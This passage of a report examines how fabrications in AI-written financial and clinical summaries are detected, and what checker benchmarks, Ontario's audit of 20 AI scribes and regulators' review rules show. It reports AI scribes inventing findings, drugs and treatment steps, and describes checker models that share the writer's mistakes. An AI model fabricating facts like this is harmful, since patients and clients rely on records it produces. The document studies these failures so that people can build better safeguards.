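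Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 95.6% of the values, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9% and GPT-4.1 89.2%. Several small open models recovered fewer than half. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's leading models would probably do better. The test also left out some of the hardest cases, because Zhang and colleagues kept a value only if three leading models agreed it could be worked out from the report.

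FAITH measures how often a model writes a wrong value, so its scores are not detection rates. It shows which mistakes to expect from a checker that uses the same kind of model. One is losing the magnitude of an amount, without which Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open model, would have scored 57.7% instead of 37.0%. Calculations with several steps also caused errors, but the main test had only ten of them, too few for a useful rate.

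### Detecting errors in long filings

PHANTOM, which Ji and colleagues published in 2025, tests how well detectors catch false answers. As Chen and colleagues describe it, each item contains a question about a filing, a faithful answer and a false one. The relevant passage is about 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), but PHANTOM surrounds it with up to 30,000 tokens of real filing text. Detectors did worse as the text got longer. Training a small model further on similar examples improved its results considerably.

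PHANTOM's false answers tend to be longer than its true ones, which makes detectors' scores on it hard to interpret. About three quarters of the false answers have at least 55 words, and about three quarters of the true ones have at most 55. A program that flagged every answer above that length would catch roughly 75% of the false answers and wrongly flag roughly 25% of the true ones, without reading any filings. A detector's score is evidence that it can check answers against filings only if it is clearly better than that.

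Chen and colleagues used PHANTOM's questions to generate new false answers of nine types, then tested a detector based on an unnamed language model. The detector missed about 22% of the errors overall, but the miss rate varied greatly by type.

| Type of planted error | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Error in the style of PHANTOM's own false answers | 46.8% |
| Faulty reasoning | 38.2% |
| Answer that departs from the instructions | 28.5% |
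| Unsupported inference | 26.4% |
| Invented reasoning | 23.6% |
| Wrong company, person or other name | 17.6% |
| Wrong period | 11.1% |
| Wrong number | 6.8% |
| Wrong or invented regulatory requirement | 5.3% |

The detector worked best when a claim conflicted with a specific item in the filing, such as a number or a rule. It was also better at catching small edits than large rewrites, possibly because a single altered figure conflicts with one table cell, while a rewritten answer may be false as a whole without containing any one phrase that the filing contradicts. The length of the filing made no difference here, unlike in PHANTOM's own tests. Some questions were much harder than others. The detector caught every planted error for 80 of the 454 questions and missed them all for four.

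The study's overall accuracy figures are less informative. The detector classified 80.2% of the answers correctly, but 3,654 of the 4,085 answers were false, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 89%. Chen and colleagues then rewrote the detector's instructions and raised its accuracy to 95.6%, but the new version received the correct answer along with the filing and the answer under test. A bank checking a new summary has no correct answer to supply, so the 95.6% does not predict how the detector would perform in use.

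FinGround's test is closer to real use, because GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo made the errors while answering questions about filings. Three finance experts labelled the claims in 1,200 answers. The main checker, a small model trained on GPT-4o's judgments, caught 90.2% of the unsupported claims, and 92.7% of its flags were right. GPT-4o as the checker caught 95.9%, at about 16 times the cost. These models are several generations old, so the scores are dated. Detection rates may not rise with each generation, however, because newer models also make fewer obvious errors in the answers being checked.

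Recomputing figures caught many more errors. On 200 calculated claims, an older method that treats every claim alike caught 57% of the errors, while FinGround caught all of them. Part of that gap may come from other differences between the two systems.

FinGround was much weaker on figures close to the truth, catching only 71.4% of invented values within 5% of the real one in a test of 50 such claims. Most misses involved percentages off by 0.3 points or less, or amounts within 2% of the right figure. A stricter numerical comparison caught 89% of the near misses but raised the false alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points. An analyst working from memory is also least likely to question a figure that is nearly right. The software and the analyst may therefore overlook the same errors, and together they would catch fewer than the formula for independent reviewers predicts.

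About 5% of the claims that FinGround approved were wrong. Compared with GPT-4o alone, it reduced the share of unsupported claims on one set of questions from 18.6% to 3.6%, but raised the share of correct final answers only from 73.4% to 75.1%. An answer can consist entirely of claims that match the filing and still be wrong, for example because it compares the wrong two years.

In 1,847 queries during the trial at the firm, the analysts reported 27 errors that the checker had missed, 15 of which were calculated figures. They could report only what they noticed, so the true number is probably higher. One of the three researchers works for Stellaris AI, which helped fund the study.

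### How far simple rules get

Written rules can find some invented figures without a language model. Li and Liu used such rules to detect the amounts their retrained models invented, and two people checked a sample of the results. The rules missed 1.1% of the invented amounts with a currency sign, 46.6% of large numbers without one, such as "3.3 billion", and 45.7% of phrases that only imply a quantity, such as "maintained stable debt levels".

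The 46.6% figure may make the rules look worse than they are. The two people disagreed about whether an amount with a currency sign should also count as a bare number, so some of the "missed" numbers may belong to amounts the rules had already caught. Phrases that imply a quantity are difficult for people too. Agreement between the two was almost perfect for currency amounts but only moderate for implied quantities, and the error rates leave out the cases they disagreed on.

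Li and Liu point out another weakness of rules that look for a number anywhere in the source. An invented figure passes if it matches an unrelated number. An annual report contains hundreds of numbers, so an invented "11%" has a fair chance of matching something, perhaps a tax rate or the share of sales in Asia. A checker has to find the right cell to avoid this. Rules are still useful as a first filter because they need little computing power and do not share a language model's error patterns.

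### Agreement with clinicians

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that compares AI-written clinical text with a patient's electronic health record. Its verdicts agreed with clinicians' combined judgment on up to 92.7% of statements, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. This is a good result given how often clinicians disagree, but the 92.7% measures agreement across all statements, not the share of errors caught.

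Suppose a set of summaries contains 1,000 statements, and clinicians judge 50 of them unsupported. A checker that agrees with the clinicians on 92.7% of the statements disagrees on 73. It could have caught all 50 unsupported statements and wrongly flagged 73 others, or missed all 50 and wrongly flagged 23, so its detection rate could be anywhere from zero to 100%. A program that approved every statement would agree with the clinicians 95% of the time.

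The range narrows when errors are common. If 300 of the 1,000 statements were unsupported, the 73 disagreements could include at most 73 misses, so the detection rate would be about 76% or higher. Finding the actual rate requires counting how many of the unsupported statements the checker flagged.

The comparison with the clinicians' 88.5% also needs care, because two clinicians can disagree when one misreads the chart, and pooling several clinicians' labels removes many such errors. A checker can therefore agree with the pooled label more often than two clinicians agree with each other, even if it judges no better than either. Some disagreements also reflect different standards for what counts as supported, in which case neither side is simply wrong.

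### Contradictions and inventions in discharge summaries

*CuraView* (Ye, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a checker on hospital discharge summaries. Software planted seven kinds of error in the summaries, for example by changing a daily dose of aspirin from 81 mg to 325 mg or "no history of diabetes" to "history of diabetes". The checker built a map of each patient's record that linked diagnoses, drugs, test results and dates, and compared every sentence with it. Across 50 patients and 1,103 sentences, it caught 90.9% of the sentences that contradicted the record, and 76.5% of its flags for contradiction were right. In real summaries with fewer errors, a smaller share of the flags would be right.

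A contradiction is easier to establish than a fabrication. If a summary mentions an appendectomy that never took place, the record may have no entry about the appendix to contradict it. Ye and colleagues put such statements into a separate class, "no support", which the 90.9% does not cover. The checker's combined score was almost the same with this class included, but invented events may have been a small part of the total, so the score doesn't show how many of them it caught.

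A missing entry is also weaker evidence of an error than a conflicting one. The patient may have had the operation at another hospital 30 years ago and mentioned it to the doctor. If a hospital flagged every statement without support in the chart, it would flag many true ones, but it would miss most pure fabrications if it flagged only contradictions.

Indirect evidence creates the opposite problem, because it can make a false statement look supported. *CuraView*'s grading system can count a statement that a patient has diabetes as weakly supported if the patient has taken metformin for a long time. That inference is often sensible, but doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome, so a summary that wrongly says such a patient has diabetes could pass.

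### Why omissions need a different check

A checker that starts from the claims in a summary will miss omissions. To find them, it has to list the facts in the source and look for each one in the summary. Language models are much worse at finding missing text than added text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models compared an original document with an edited version. For added text, the models scored between 86.2% and 99.5% on a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are right. For deleted text, the scores fell by an average of 56.9%.

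A model can compare an added sentence with the original, but a deleted sentence leaves no words in the edited version to prompt a comparison. The models in AbsenceBench also had the complete original. A hospital has only a transcript or chart to check a note against, and a good note leaves most of that out, so the checker must judge which missing facts matter.

Physicians who reviewed AI replies to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness at catching omissions seems specific to software. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* concludes that hospitals need separate detectors for what is present and what is missing. An earlier method, MED-OMIT, lists the facts in a consultation and weights each by its importance. A low rate of flagged fabrications therefore does not assure a hospital that a note is complete.

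### Software and people on the same task

Primary care physicians, who corrected one third of the faulty drafts, had a harder task than FinGround, so their result cannot fairly be compared with its 90%. FinGround compared factual claims with a filing, while the physicians had to notice bad medical advice in the middle of other work, without being told that some drafts were faulty.

In two of the studies described earlier, people and software looked for the same errors. In Guangzhou, the language model did better than most of the radiologists, while in the study of clinical notes, doctors did better than the 2024 models. The results may differ because the Guangzhou study used a later model, or because its radiology reports were short and often contradicted themselves. Neither study tested whether people and software missed the same errors, which determines how much a hospital would gain from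 using both.

### Planted and natural errors

Researchers plant errors to test software, as they do to test clinicians, because natural errors are too rare and unpredictable to collect easily, and someone has to find them before anyone can count how many were missed. *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (2025) compared testing with planted and natural errors, using summaries of conversations between patients and clinicians. For one set, the researchers removed facts from the conversations so that the summaries would contain unsupported statements. The other set contained errors that language models had made in ordinary summarising.

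Detectors designed for general text struggled with the clinical errors, and a detector's performance on the controlled set, where the errors were planted, did not reliably predict its performance on natural errors. Hospitals therefore have reason to be wary of a vendor's detection rate if it comes only from planted errors. But the study's own detectors, which used language models and were developed on the controlled set, worked well on natural errors too, so planted errors can evidently be good enough for building a checker.

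One reason for the gap is that planted errors can carry traces of how someone made them, like the extra length in PHANTOM. Another is how studies select the errors they count. In Chen and colleagues' study, a third of the attempts to produce an error in PHANTOM's style failed, as did a fifth of the attempts to plant a wrong name. A separate verification step excluded these failures from the count of errors. If that step relied on a language model, it would also have excluded real errors that such models don't recognise, which are the ones a checker is most likely to miss.

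Errors also differ from one model to another. FinGround's detection rate was 90.2% on text by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but 86.8% on text by Llama 3 70B and 85.2% on text by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The drop is modest, but the model that writes the summaries in a commercial product can change with any update, and the buyer may not hear about it. The checker may then be used on text from a different model than the one it was tested on.

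### When the writer and the checker make the same mistake

A common way to check an answer without a source is to ask the model the same question several times. If the model is inventing the answer, it may give a different one each time, as with the three wrong titles for Kalai's thesis. This method fails when the model repeats the same mistake.

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested three small open models on about 6,100 questions about company filings and sampled eight more answers to each. When all eight agreed with the original answer, it was still wrong 15 to 23% of the time. These errors made up 5 to 19% of all answers, depending on the model. Asking the model whether its answer was correct did not help much either. The best signal a user could read from the model's output scored between 0.55 and 0.63 on these unanimous answers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

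The problem also affects larger models. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, staff at the bank BNY sampled ten responses to each question about a set of synthetic financial texts with easily confused names. In 99% of the cases with a hallucination, all ten responses had the same meaning. With GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, the standard measure of disagreement did no better than guessing. A finer measure, which also registers small differences in meaning, reached 0.75, so the responses still contained some useful information.

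A checker that reads the source has an advantage, but it can misread the source in the same way as the writer. In the shopping-centre example from FAITH, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both ignored the mortgage and answered $55.9 million. If one had written the summary and the other had checked it, the check would have confirmed the error, even though different companies built the two models.

Zhang and colleagues also compared three leading models with finance experts on whether a hidden value could be worked out from the report. All three models answered yes in 287 cases, and the experts disagreed in 11 of them. All three answered no in 627 cases, and the experts disagreed in one. Unanimous answers were therefore usually right, but models from three different companies still made some of the same mistakes.

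Doing the arithmetic outside the language model removes some errors. In 38 to 53% of the unanimous errors in Wang's study, the model found the right figures but used the wrong operation or miscalculated. Recomputing the result could catch these errors if the checker chose the right formula. Another 27 to 38% involved a missing or wrong figure, such as one from another year. Recalculating with the same wrong figure would only reproduce the wrong answer, so the checker has to search the filing independently for the right one.

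Wang also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise likely errors from the model's internal activity while it wrote the answer. For one model, a reviewer who read the 20% of answers that the probe ranked as most suspect would have found 45% of all errors, compared with 37% if the answers were ranked by the model's own assessment and 20% if they were chosen at random. The other 55% of errors would be in answers that nobody read. A firm can use a probe only if it can access the model's internal activity, and a probe trained on one set of questions did poorly on another.

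### Errors already in the source

Guo and colleagues warn that "supported" means only that a claim agrees with the source. If a false diagnosis of diabetes has entered a patient's record, every later summary that repeats it will pass the check, possibly with a link to the false entry. A reviewer who trusts the checker may then be less likely to question the diagnosis. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend regular spot checks.

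An ambient scribe may introduce an error before it writes any summary. If it transcribes a drug's name incorrectly, a note that repeats the wrong name will still match the transcript. The checker would need the recording, which may itself be inaudible. A pharmacy record could expose the conflict, unless someone had filled it in from the same note.

Agreement between documents is only useful if they are independent. A hospital letter, a referral and a family doctor's summary may all list the same false allergy because it was copied from one to the next. A checker that counts them as separate sources would find three documents supporting the allergy, even though the patient could easily correct the error.

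## Review procedures and what is known of how they work

Hospitals and financial firms rely mainly on four checks: testing a product before they buy it, having a named professional approve each document, auditing a sample of finished documents, and collecting reports of errors. Testing before purchase is the best documented, because in May 2026 Ontario's auditor general, Shelley Spence, published test results for 20 ambient scribes that the province had approved, all of which had made errors.

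### Ontario's test of 20 scribes

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, ran the test while choosing which companies could sell scribes to doctors and other health professionals under an arrangement that began in April 2025. Spence's office reviewed the agency's records but did not test any scribes itself.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that every bidder received the same two recordings of simulated consultations, used its AI scribe to turn them into notes, and sent the notes back. Medical professionals from two provincial health organisations then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

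| Problem in the notes | Approved vendors affected |
|---|---|
| Fabricated information | 9 of 20 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Key mental-health details missing in at least one test | 17 of 20 |
| Key mental-health details missing in both tests | 6 of 20 |

Some scribes added steps to the treatment plan that nobody had mentioned, such as blood tests or a referral for therapy. Others recorded that the patient had anxiety, or that there were "no masses found", though neither came up in the recordings. An invented normal finding is especially dangerous because a doctor who reads it later may think a colleague has already looked for a lump.

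The audit gives the share of vendors with a problem, which is higher than the share of notes. If every note had the same independent chance of containing a fabrication, that chance would be

1 − √(1 − 9/20) ≈ 26%

This is only a rough guide, because all the vendors worked from the same two recordings, and one of them may have been unusually hard. The vendors also produced their notes unsupervised. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but a vendor could have run each recording several times and sent in the best result, in which case the scribes are less accurate than their results indicate. The results are also old. Participants in a discussion held by the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, said the findings apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025 (C.D. Howe Institute, 2026). The institute concludes that public bodies need to keep re-testing, since accuracy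 can change in either direction.

### Why the vendors were approved

Vendors first had to confirm that they met a list of mandatory requirements, including the ability to produce comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario accepted their word for this and then scored each bid out of 530 points, with 371 needed for approval. The accuracy of the notes was worth 20 points, or 4% of the total, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159.

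No criterion had a minimum score, so a vendor could get zero for accuracy and still be approved. The average approved vendor scored 405 points, 12 of them for accuracy, and would have passed comfortably without those 12. The evaluators found the errors, but the scoring system made it almost impossible for their findings to change the outcome.

Spence recommended giving accuracy, security and bias more weight and setting minimum scores. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future, but refused to change the weights because it thought the mandatory and scored criteria were sufficient together. It also agreed to consider live demonstrations.

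In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026), doctors who use scribes argue that the agency's reliance on unverified information from vendors matters more than the hallucinations. That is a fair criticism of the security checks, since 11 of the 20 approved vendors had submitted no outside audit or certification. But it doesn't explain the decision on accuracy, where the agency had evidence from its own evaluators and gave it little weight.

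Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors occurred while officials were reviewing the scribes and "not actually in operational use with doctors", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. The test notes were not patient records, and the audit does not show that a false entry reached a real chart. But officials test a product to learn how it will perform once doctors use it. According to Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients*, Spence said that about 5,000 Ontario doctors use the scribes and that she had asked her own doctor to look at the transcript after her visit.

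The minister's argument would be stronger with evidence that doctors remove such errors before signing. Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes* reports that two ministries said doctors were required to review the notes and that they knew of no harm to patients. OntarioMD, one of the organisations that evaluated the notes, had issued guidelines on this review, but the AI scribes were not required to make doctors confirm they had done the review. Spence recommended adding this confirmation, and Supply Ontario agreed to find out whether it was feasible.

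### The Pieces settlement

A hospital that does no testing of its own has to rely on the vendor's figures. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sold software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces after an investigation found that its accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals.

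Pieces Technologies denied wrongdoing and paid nothing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that the company agreed to either explain what its accuracy figures mean or have an independent party substantiate them. The attorney general's announcement included no corrected rate, so we can't tell from the case how often the software invented something.

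The advertised figure should have raised questions anyway, because a rate that low is very hard to establish. To be 95% confident that fewer than one summary in 100,000 contains a severe hallucination, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. At three minutes each, that is 15,000 hours of work, and the reviewers would have to catch every severe error. A hospital that discharges 10,000 patients a year would expect one such error per decade at the advertised rate, so it could not confirm the figure from its own experience either. A few severe errors in the first year, however, would be good evidence against the figure.

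A buyer also needs to know which errors the company graded as severe, whether the rate is per summary or per sentence, and whether the company counted errors before or after clinicians corrected the drafts. If it counted them afterward, a low rate may be due more to the clinicians' corrections than to the software.

### Rules for clinicians in England

Spence's report presents England as a better example because NHS England tells organisations to use only scribes that their suppliers have registered as medical devices. The difference from Ontario is smaller than this suggests, because suppliers on NHS England's national registry certify themselves. NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete and does not endorse any supplier. It also advises buyers to ask for evidence on error and omission rates and to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. A hospital that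 followed this advice would know much more about its scribe than Ontario's scoring system required.

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the user accountable for the accuracy of what enters the record. The user must check the notes every time, "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", and correct any errors before adding them to the record. If the scribe has translated a consultation, someone who understands the language may also need to check the notes.

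The guidance doesn't define a meaningful review. A clinician could read the note once and check it against memory, or compare every line with the transcript, and either might qualify. The guidance also suggests ending letters with a statement that a health professional has reviewed the content. A later reader should take little reassurance from this statement, because it would be the same after a ten-second review as after a ten-minute one.

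NHS England tells organisations to use policies, training and, where needed, audits to make sure that staff check outputs thoroughly. No national figure appears to exist for how many organisations do this or what the audits find. In the United States, AHRQ describes the clinician as the "final filter", which also makes the person who signs responsible for checking.

### Rules for brokers, banks and auditors

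Financial regulators have written less specific rules for reviewers. FINRA's *GenAI* guidance leaves most details of supervision to brokerage firms. It suggests that firms test models for accuracy, store prompts and outputs, record which model version they used, and have people regularly check outputs for errors.

The records would be valuable even though they would not catch invented data by themselves. A firm could compare the original output with the published document to see which invented figures its analysts had removed and which they had let through. It would also need the version number to tell whether a sudden rise in errors came from an update to the model or from less careful reviewers.

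Shaw (2026) reports in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that few financial firms have adopted clear policies on human oversight of AI, though they use it more than ever.

The most relevant supervisory guidance for American banks excludes generative AI. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their guidance on model risk, which covers testing and monitoring the quantitative models banks use. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that generative AI is too new and changes too quickly to be included. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers.

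Banks must still manage the risks of generative AI under the general expectations that apply to all their activities, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The agencies plan to ask banks for information on how they use it, and regulators have already begun asking individual banks, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. But they are not yet telling banks what to do, so an employee reviewing an AI summary of a loan file has no specific federal standard for checking it.

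An article on Mondaq explains that the usual methods of validating a model assume that the same input gives the same output, and that there is a right answer to compare it with. A language model can summarise the same report in two different ways, and both may be acceptable. This makes it harder to approve the model once and rely on that approval afterwards. Reviewers can still check a particular summary, because they can compare details such as revenue figures with the filing.

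*Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, lists fabrications, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies as separate faults that a language model can introduce into audit work. It also describes how a small error can grow as one component of a system passes its output to the next. An auditor who reads only the final summary might then see a confident conclusion with no sign of the minor misreading behind it.

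The FRC also says that the person using the tool can cause errors. An auditor who asks for a summary of a complex document without saying what matters may get one that shortens every part equally and loses details relevant to the audit. Another might upload last year's memo, which contains outdated facts. In both cases the software could do what the auditor asked and still produce a misleading summary.

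The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) lists four kinds of safeguard: system design, certification of the tool, staff education and governance, and human review. It leaves the amount of each to professional judgement. According to ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, the human auditor remains accountable in every case, and the FRC's worked examples include a summary of board minutes.

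| Body | What it expects of reviewers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NHS England | Check every note and correct errors before it enters the record | National guidance; the user is accountable |
| FINRA | Regularly check outputs for errors | A suggestion, under a binding duty to supervise |
| OCC and other US bank supervisors | Nothing specific to generative AI | General risk-management expectations apply |
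| FRC | Review outputs to an extent that suits the tool and its use | Guidance; the auditor is accountable |

None of these bodies appears to publish figures on how often reviewers do the checks or how many fabrications they catch. An inspector can confirm that a hospital or firm has a review policy, but this is little evidence that reviewers catch fabrications, since Deloitte also had such a policy when it delivered its Australian welfare report.

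### Auditing signed documents

An institution can measure its own detection rate if it keeps the recording, the software's draft and the signed note for a random sample of consultations. Comparing the draft with the recording shows how many fabrications the software made, and checking the signed note shows how many remain. If 600 drafts contain 30 fabrications and 20 remain after signing, the clinicians have removed a third of them. About 3% of the signed notes then contain a fabrication, assuming no note has more than one.

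This method uses the product's own mistakes and clinicians working at their normal speed, unlike an experiment with planted errors. It would also work in a bank or consulting firm, with the source documents in place of the recording.

NHS England recommends continuing audits of clinical notes, but it also allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed the summary. Its suggested wording for patients says that the recording "will be deleted once I have checked that the notes are accurate". Deletion protects patients' privacy, but it prevents auditors from checking the summary against the recording. The guidance allows organisations to keep recordings for longer to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy, so a hospital could keep a small random sample if it told patients.

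The audit sample has to be large enough to detect rare fabrications. If 1% of signed notes contain a fabrication, an audit of 50 notes has about a 61% chance of finding none, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that its review works. With 300 notes, that chance falls to about 5%. The auditors would also miss some errors, especially if they read quickly.

Sampling is a poor way to catch individual errors, however. A hospital that audits 2% of its notes can correct only about 2% of the fabrications that got past its clinicians, and some of those will already have influenced a decision. Sampling is mainly useful for deciding whether to change the software or give clinicians more time.

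### Reports of errors

NHS England tells organisations to record safety problems in their local incident systems and to report concerns about medical devices to the national regulator. These reports can be very useful because one product may make the same mistake in thousands of notes. If a clinician reports that an AI scribe records physical examinations in notes of telephone calls, the supplier can correct the fault for every user.

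Incident systems are much less useful for judging how many errors get through, because someone has to notice the error, recognise that software caused it and take the time to report it. Staff who corrected a wrong diagnosis for one of Healthwatch England's respondents called it a typo, so an incident system would probably not have recorded it as an AI error.

The lack of reported harm in Ontario is weak evidence of safety. If 5,000 doctors each sign 20 scribe notes a day, they sign 100,000 notes in total. Even at the rate Pieces advertised, one severe hallucination per 100,000 notes, there would be about one a day in the province. Many would cause no harm, and doctors would delete others, but there could easily be dozens of serious false entries a year without a single official report.

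### Sign-off and the time to check

All these arrangements depend heavily on the person who signs. The main argument for relying on the signer is that a clinician who has just seen the patient can correct the note from memory before anyone relies on it. If the clinician, the hospital and the software company shared responsibility, each might assume that another had checked.

This argument is convincing for a consultation note signed soon after the appointment, but weaker for a discharge summary or an analyst's report, where the signer may know little about the facts in the document.

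The main objection to sign-off is that it makes clinicians responsible for errors without giving them time to find them. In Asgari and colleagues' study, the notes averaged about 29 sentences and the transcripts about 110. If sentences average 15 words in the notes and 10 in the transcripts, a clinician reading at 240 words a minute would need about six and a half minutes to read both once. For 25 consultations a day, the reading alone would take more than two and a half hours, before any time spent comparing the two or correcting mistakes. Few clinicians have that time, and a scribe that required this much reading would probably not save them any.

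Reading only the note would take under two minutes, or about 45 minutes a day. A clinician could read the note and open the transcript only to check drugs, doses, allergies and examination findings. This seems a reasonable compromise for a doctor who remembers the consultation. It would still miss many omissions, and it depends on the doctor noticing which other sentences look doubtful.

There seem to be no published log data on how long clinicians spend checking AI drafts before they sign. The Kyoto hospital's median of 10 minutes per discharge summary included writing as well as checking, and the Mount Sinai survey recorded clinicians' attitudes to verification, not their behaviour.

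Scribe software could record how long a draft was open, whether the clinician looked at the transcript and what they changed. A long open time or an edit wouldn't prove that the clinician had checked the note, since a draft can stay open while the doctor talks to a patient, and the primary care physicians who edited faulty messages often left the error in place. But a note signed four seconds after it appeared has not had a meaningful review. If a hospital found thousands of those, it would know that its main safeguard wasn't operating, even without checking the notes for fabrications.

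The confirmation Spence recommended would provide much weaker evidence. A clinician can tick a box as quickly as they can sign, and after a few hundred notes many will probably do it automatically. The confirmation would make it easier to establish who was responsible after an error, but there is no evidence that it would help anyone find one.

Blame, like a fine, works only if someone later finds the error, which the case reports suggest is uncommon. Blame also doesn't give doctors more time between appointments, and the hospital usually controls the schedule. English law may partly correct this imbalance. NHS England warns organisations that they may remain liable for claims arising from AI products, because they can't transfer the duty of care they owe patients. This possible liability is a financial reason for hospitals to give doctors time to look for errors such as false allergy entries.
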